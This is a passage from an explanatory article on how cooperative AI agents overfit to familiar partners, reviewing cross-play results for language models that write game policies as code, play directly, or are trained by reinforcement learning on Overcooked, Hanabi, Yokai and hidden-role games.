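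Broad training can also make an agent worse at any one task. McKee and colleagues' agents scored about a fifth lower on their training levels when they trained in 10,000 kitchens instead of 100, and cross-environment agents scored lower with people than E3T agents that had trained in the kitchen being tested. But in the competitive games, agents with broad training beat specialists on the specialists' own maps. A specialist trained only against itself on one map may have weaknesses that its training never exposed, and an opponent with broader experience is more likely to find them. In a cooperative game, partners don't try to exploit each other's weaknesses, and two specialists that share a convention can be very efficient.

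Fine-tuning can recover some of the lost specialisation. Jha and colleagues made a copy of their general agent for each of the five original kitchens and trained it there for another 100 million steps, about 3% of the original training. Cross-play scores in those kitchens rose substantially, but the copies did worse than the general agent in 100 new kitchens. A company could keep the general agent and fine-tune a copy for each customer, though it would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever a customer rearranged the kitchen.

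## Do language models overfit to their co-players in the same way?

Jha and colleagues' general cook needed 3 billion steps of practice before it could work in an unfamiliar kitchen. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it can read the rules of a game and play without practice. It can write a policy as a computer program that then plays on its own, or it can play directly, choosing each action based on a description of the situation. Developers can also train it further by reinforcement learning on games.

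Only this further training changes the network, so only a model trained this way can adapt to its co-players as earlier agents did. But a model that writes a program or picks a move without this training can still choose an arbitrary convention, and will then fail with new partners, as a self-play agent does.

### Policies written as code

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found this failure. The experiments used nine small cooperative games, including a version of the cat-or-dog game in which Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, while signalling with the light uses up no points but is risky. The prompt explained cross-play and asked for policies that would do well in it, and each model wrote its program in a single attempt.

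Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs that scored clearly worse when paired with programs from other runs than when paired with copies of themselves. Many programs signalled with the light, often using a code based on alphabetical order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat, although "off" comes first in the alphabet. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

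In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues got very different results with newer models. They gave each model a description of the game and a coding harness, which is software that lets a model edit files and run programs. Each model had two hours to write, test and revise a policy, without access to the internet or the simulator's source code.

The model received feedback only from self-play, but it was instructed to score as high as possible with independently written partners and to avoid private conventions. It therefore had to predict which version of its program would work best with unfamiliar partners. Each run started in a fresh session with a reworded prompt and had no access to the work of other runs. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

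The table gives average scores on OvercookedV2, first in self-play and then in cross-play between six runs of the same model.

| Layout | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, Simple | 149 / 129 | 139 / 130 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, Ring | 152 / 133 | 147 / 130 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, Simple | 180 / 155 | 172 / 168 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
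| Test-Time Protocol, Wide | 214 / 202 | 209 / 120 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook, Simple | 207 / 174 | 198 / 197 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, Wide | 185 / 162 | 202 / 193 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

All four models beat every earlier method in cross-play on every layout. The earlier methods averaged at most 112 on the simpler Demo Cook layout and at most 83 on any other. Some gaps between self-play and cross-play remain, the largest of which is 89 points, for Claude Opus 5 on the wide Test-Time Protocol layout. Weaker models did much worse. On the same layout, programs by GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 67 in self-play and 4 in cross-play.

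Many of the programs adapt to their partner during the game. In the Test-Time Protocol layouts, one cook sees the recipe but has no button to show it to the other. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs for the uninformed cook assigns probabilities to 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that it means nothing, and updates them based on how the partner's signals change around deliveries. A program for the informed cook signals by placing markers on the counters, and switches to a different pattern if the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the partner starts the wrong soup. Such programs don't need to share a signalling code in advance, because at least one cook can learn or change it as they play.

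The coding agents also set records in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and move them to group the colours. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. In a version with imperfect memory, earlier methods scored almost nothing, while Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in that version, but over only 25 games.

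To find out why their results differed from the earlier ones, Chirra and colleagues also had three models write policies in a single attempt. GPT-6 Astra still beat the best conventionally trained agents in cross-play in all ten test environments except Hanabi. Revision improved on the single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons, for example from 5.7 to 7.3 in nine-card Yokai. Most of the change therefore seems to come from better models, and some from the chance to revise. The comparison is indirect, because the researchers did not repeat the nine small games.

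### Hanabi and the hybrid policy

The programs were weaker in Hanabi. The table gives average two-player scores out of 25. Some runs included a written description of the beginner-level H-group conventions, which the Will-Hanabi bot follows.

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no description | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
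| Claude Fable 5.1, no description | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with description | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with description | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid, based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Conventionally trained networks score over 24 in cross-play but under 6 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The programs show the opposite pattern, especially when the model has read the conventions. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of hints, whereas a recurrent network can learn to do so over billions of steps.

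The description made no clear difference with the bots trained on human games, even though the people in those games also used H-group conventions. Perhaps many of those players were above the beginners' level.

The hybrid combines both approaches. It is a recurrent network that learns by self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the program's choices. Training minimises

L_SP + λ · L_code, with L_code = −E[ log π(a_code | h) ],

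where L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, a_code is the move the program would make after history h, and λ is 0.2. Self-play alone could settle on any of a great many conventions. The penalty favours the program's, while the network still learns to play well from its own experience.

The hybrids matched the trained networks in cross-play and had the highest scores with both kinds of bot. They scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot's average of 21.05 with a copy of itself. This advantage disappeared with more players. In five-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 20.91 with the bot, and the hybrid based on them averaged 20.03.

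### Does a stronger model overfit less?

Chirra and colleagues also compared two goals on OvercookedV2, using the same models, tools and time limit. In some runs, the model had to maximise its self-play score, and the version with the highest score became the final policy. In others, it had to maximise its score with strangers, and the model chose the final policy itself.

When the goal was self-play, stronger models scored higher in self-play but also had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. When the goal was to work with strangers, stronger models scored higher in cross-play. A stronger model is better at both finding and avoiding specialised conventions, and its goal determines which it does, so greater ability does not prevent overfitting by itself.

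In conventional training, researchers have to build the goal of working with unfamiliar partners into the algorithm, as in other-play. A capable language model can instead follow an instruction to avoid private conventions, even without being given a cross-play score.

The instruction may not explain the whole difference, because the final policies were also selected differently in the two groups of runs. Automatically keeping the version with the highest self-play score by itself favours specialised policies.

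### Did the models already know the games?

OvercookedV2 was public before these models appeared, so their training data might have included descriptions of its layouts and how to solve them. To test this, Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six layouts, describe the coordination problem in each and draw the maps. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the layouts or describe any of the problems. Both Claude models tested named all six layouts, but no model drew any map exactly.

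A model can use knowledge that it fails to recall when asked, so these answers do not rule out that knowledge of the benchmark had an influence. But if that knowledge were decisive, Claude Fable 5.1 should have clearly outperformed GPT-6 Astra. Instead, each did better on three of the six layouts in cross-play.

Two new layouts, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, are better evidence because the models cannot have read about them. Coding agents from four models averaged between 45 and 69 in cross-play on Block Grid and between 59 and 77 on Pipeline Cook. Networks trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 and 80 with their own partners, but only 31 and 36 in cross-play. The coding agents' programs were generally less efficient than a specialised pair but lost little with a new partner. Chirra and colleagues compared them only with ordinary self-play on these layouts, so networks trained with better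 methods might have scored closer to the programs in cross-play.

Prior knowledge probably matters more in Hanabi. The H-group conventions are on a public website, and the models earned 83–89% of the points on questions about them. Without a description of the conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, far more than any of the conventionally trained networks. However, the models were worse at applying the conventions than at recalling them. They solved only 42–75% of worked examples, and their scores with the bot rose by several points when they were given the description.

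### Are the partners really strangers?

Six runs of the same language model have much more in common than six networks trained from scratch. Rewording the prompt removes only those shared conventions that depend on its wording. Chirra and colleagues therefore also paired programs written by different models. These pairs still beat the best earlier cross-play score in every OvercookedV2 and Yokai environment that had one. The highest scores came from pairing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, models from rival companies.

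Even models from rival companies have probably learned from much of the same public text, which can give them shared focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as options that stand out for reasons beyond the payoffs. For example, two people who need to meet in a strange town but have not agreed on a place might both go to the main station. Two programs could similarly coordinate by both picking the first ingredient on the list. Their cross-play score would be genuine, but it would drop with a partner that does not share this habit.

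Whether this is a flaw depends on which partners the programs will have. If those partners are also programs written by language models, a shared background is a lasting advantage. People share some of that background, and Chirra and colleagues point out that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean when they work with strangers. But the study included no human players, and every partner in OvercookedV2 and Yokai was a program written by a language model. Only the Hanabi bots were not, and the programs' scores with them depended heavily on which conventions the bot used.

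### Playing directly

When a language model plays directly, it has to predict what its partner will do without first testing a policy. In the cat-or-dog game of Hayler and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither code was better, then chose "light on" for cat because that seemed usual. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "light on" for dog as the natural convention. Gemini used its code consistently, so it did well with copies of itself, as a self-play agent does.

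GPT-5.2 did not even have a consistent code. As Alice, it paid to remove the wall about 75% of the time. When told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal. GPT-5.2 and another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, often failed in seven of the nine games, even with copies of themselves.

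Stronger models were not reliably better at this. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best policy in the cat-or-dog game, while several larger ones did not. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although its programs coordinated well in OvercookedV2. The difference may be that the programs had been tested for hours and could adapt during a long game, while Alice chooses only once.

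Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text to include in every model's prompt. Their version is an instruction to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace, and any division of roles that could just as well be reversed. The shared text serves the same purpose as the agreed training method in other-play. With it, models consistently removed the wall, and Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games. But in games that required players to form a convention during play, the text made models keep to the safe option. For models that wrote programs, it narrowed the gap in only two games.

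Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested how well copies of the same model coordinate without communicating. They gave 13 models a series of one-round games, told them that the other players were running the same model, and shuffled the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not help. If a is the players' total payoff, N the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, O the best possible total and W the worst, the score is

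(a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N) / (N − W) otherwise.

Suppose two players earn 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. In the symmetric equilibrium, each chooses its favourite 60% of the time and they average 1.2 each, so N is 2.4. Two copies that both choose A earn 5 in total and score 1. If each chooses its favourite, they earn nothing and score −1.

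With two players, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. The other 11 models were small open-weight models, and their results varied widely. Several did well when both players had to choose the same action, but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones. Two copies that reason identically tend to make the same choice, which is a disadvantage if, for example, only one can use a doorway.

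Scores were much lower in games with four to six players split into two teams. With two actions to choose from, most models scored below the equilibrium in several kinds of game. With three actions, nearly all models scored below it in nearly every kind. This drop is weak evidence about the strongest models, because the researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games to save money. All the players were also copies of one model, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can coordinate with unfamiliar players.

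Teams of language models can also overfit when developers optimise how the models divide the work. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) used algorithms that choose each model's role and whose messages it receives, but leave the models themselves unchanged. A team optimised for yes-or-no questions answered 72.5% of them correctly but 0.6% of multiple-choice questions about law, while a team optimised for the law questions answered 63.5% of those correctly. Some members of the first team kept answering "true" when they had to choose from a list. Other teams maintained their scores on new subjects even though members ignored their roles, apparently because a single model could solve the problems alone.

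### Language models trained on games

Reinforcement learning can make a language model overfit in the same way as other networks. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three games of hidden roles. In Werewolves, for example, the villagers discuss and vote on who the werewolves among them are. The model first imitated winning players, then learned from wins and losses. The researchers compared three ways of doing this:

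- In single-seat training, the model controlled one player. Frozen copies of its earlier self were its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, controlled the other side.
- In whole-team training, it controlled every player on one side against Gemma.
- In self-play, it controlled both sides.

They then tested it against Gemma on the three training games and on three held-out games of the same type. In these tests it controlled its whole team.

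| Training | Wins in training games | Wins in held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Single seat | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole team | 80.3% | about 47% |
| Self-play, after 40 steps | 68.6% | 42.8% |

Self-play collapsed after about 90 training steps, when the model began to write endless text, and the same happened after a restart. None of the 12 single-seat runs collapsed.

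The advantage of single-seat over whole-team training is less certain. The 54.4% comes from the best point of the best run. A repeat of that run had fallen to 38.1% after the same number of steps, and ten shorter runs averaged 45.8%, about the same as whole-team training. The model's teammates in the tests were copies of itself, so the results measure how well it plays new games, not how well it works with unfamiliar teammates.

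Longer training caused overfitting to the games. Between steps 180 and 240, the win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in the held-out ones. In the held-out game Resistance, spies win by sabotaging missions. As a spy, the model sabotaged 98% of missions at step 180 but only 60% at step 240.

The model also overfitted to its training opponent, but only in one role. The researchers tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against in training.

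| Role and opponent | Wins after imitation | Wins after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8 | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority side has to find the hidden players, and the model learned to do this by sharing information and voting with its teammates, which helps against any opponent. The hidden side has to avoid suspicion, and the tactics that work against Gemma evidently do not work against Qwen3.8. He et al. suggest training against a wider range of opponents.

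Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, did this with the same small model in tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker. The model played three games in a row against one opponent, wrote notes after each, and learned mainly from the result of the last game. It later drew every tic-tac-toe game against a search program it had not played in training. But its training opponents had included similar search programs, and tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw if both sides play well, so this is a weak test of adaptation to new opponents.

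Varying the games helps too. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to invent two-player games and checked each one by having a different model reimplement it from the written rules. The 26 new games, three existing ones and variations on all of them made 336 versions in total. Models first imitated a larger model's self-play on these games, then trained by self-play.

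With the amount of imitation data held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised a model's average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning from 59.1% to 63.5%. With the number of families fixed at 29, adding recorded games beyond about 1,000 made almost no difference. As in the warehouse experiments, adding variety helped more than adding data. But the model took these tests alone, so the scores don't show whether training on many games also helps a language model play with unfamiliar partners.
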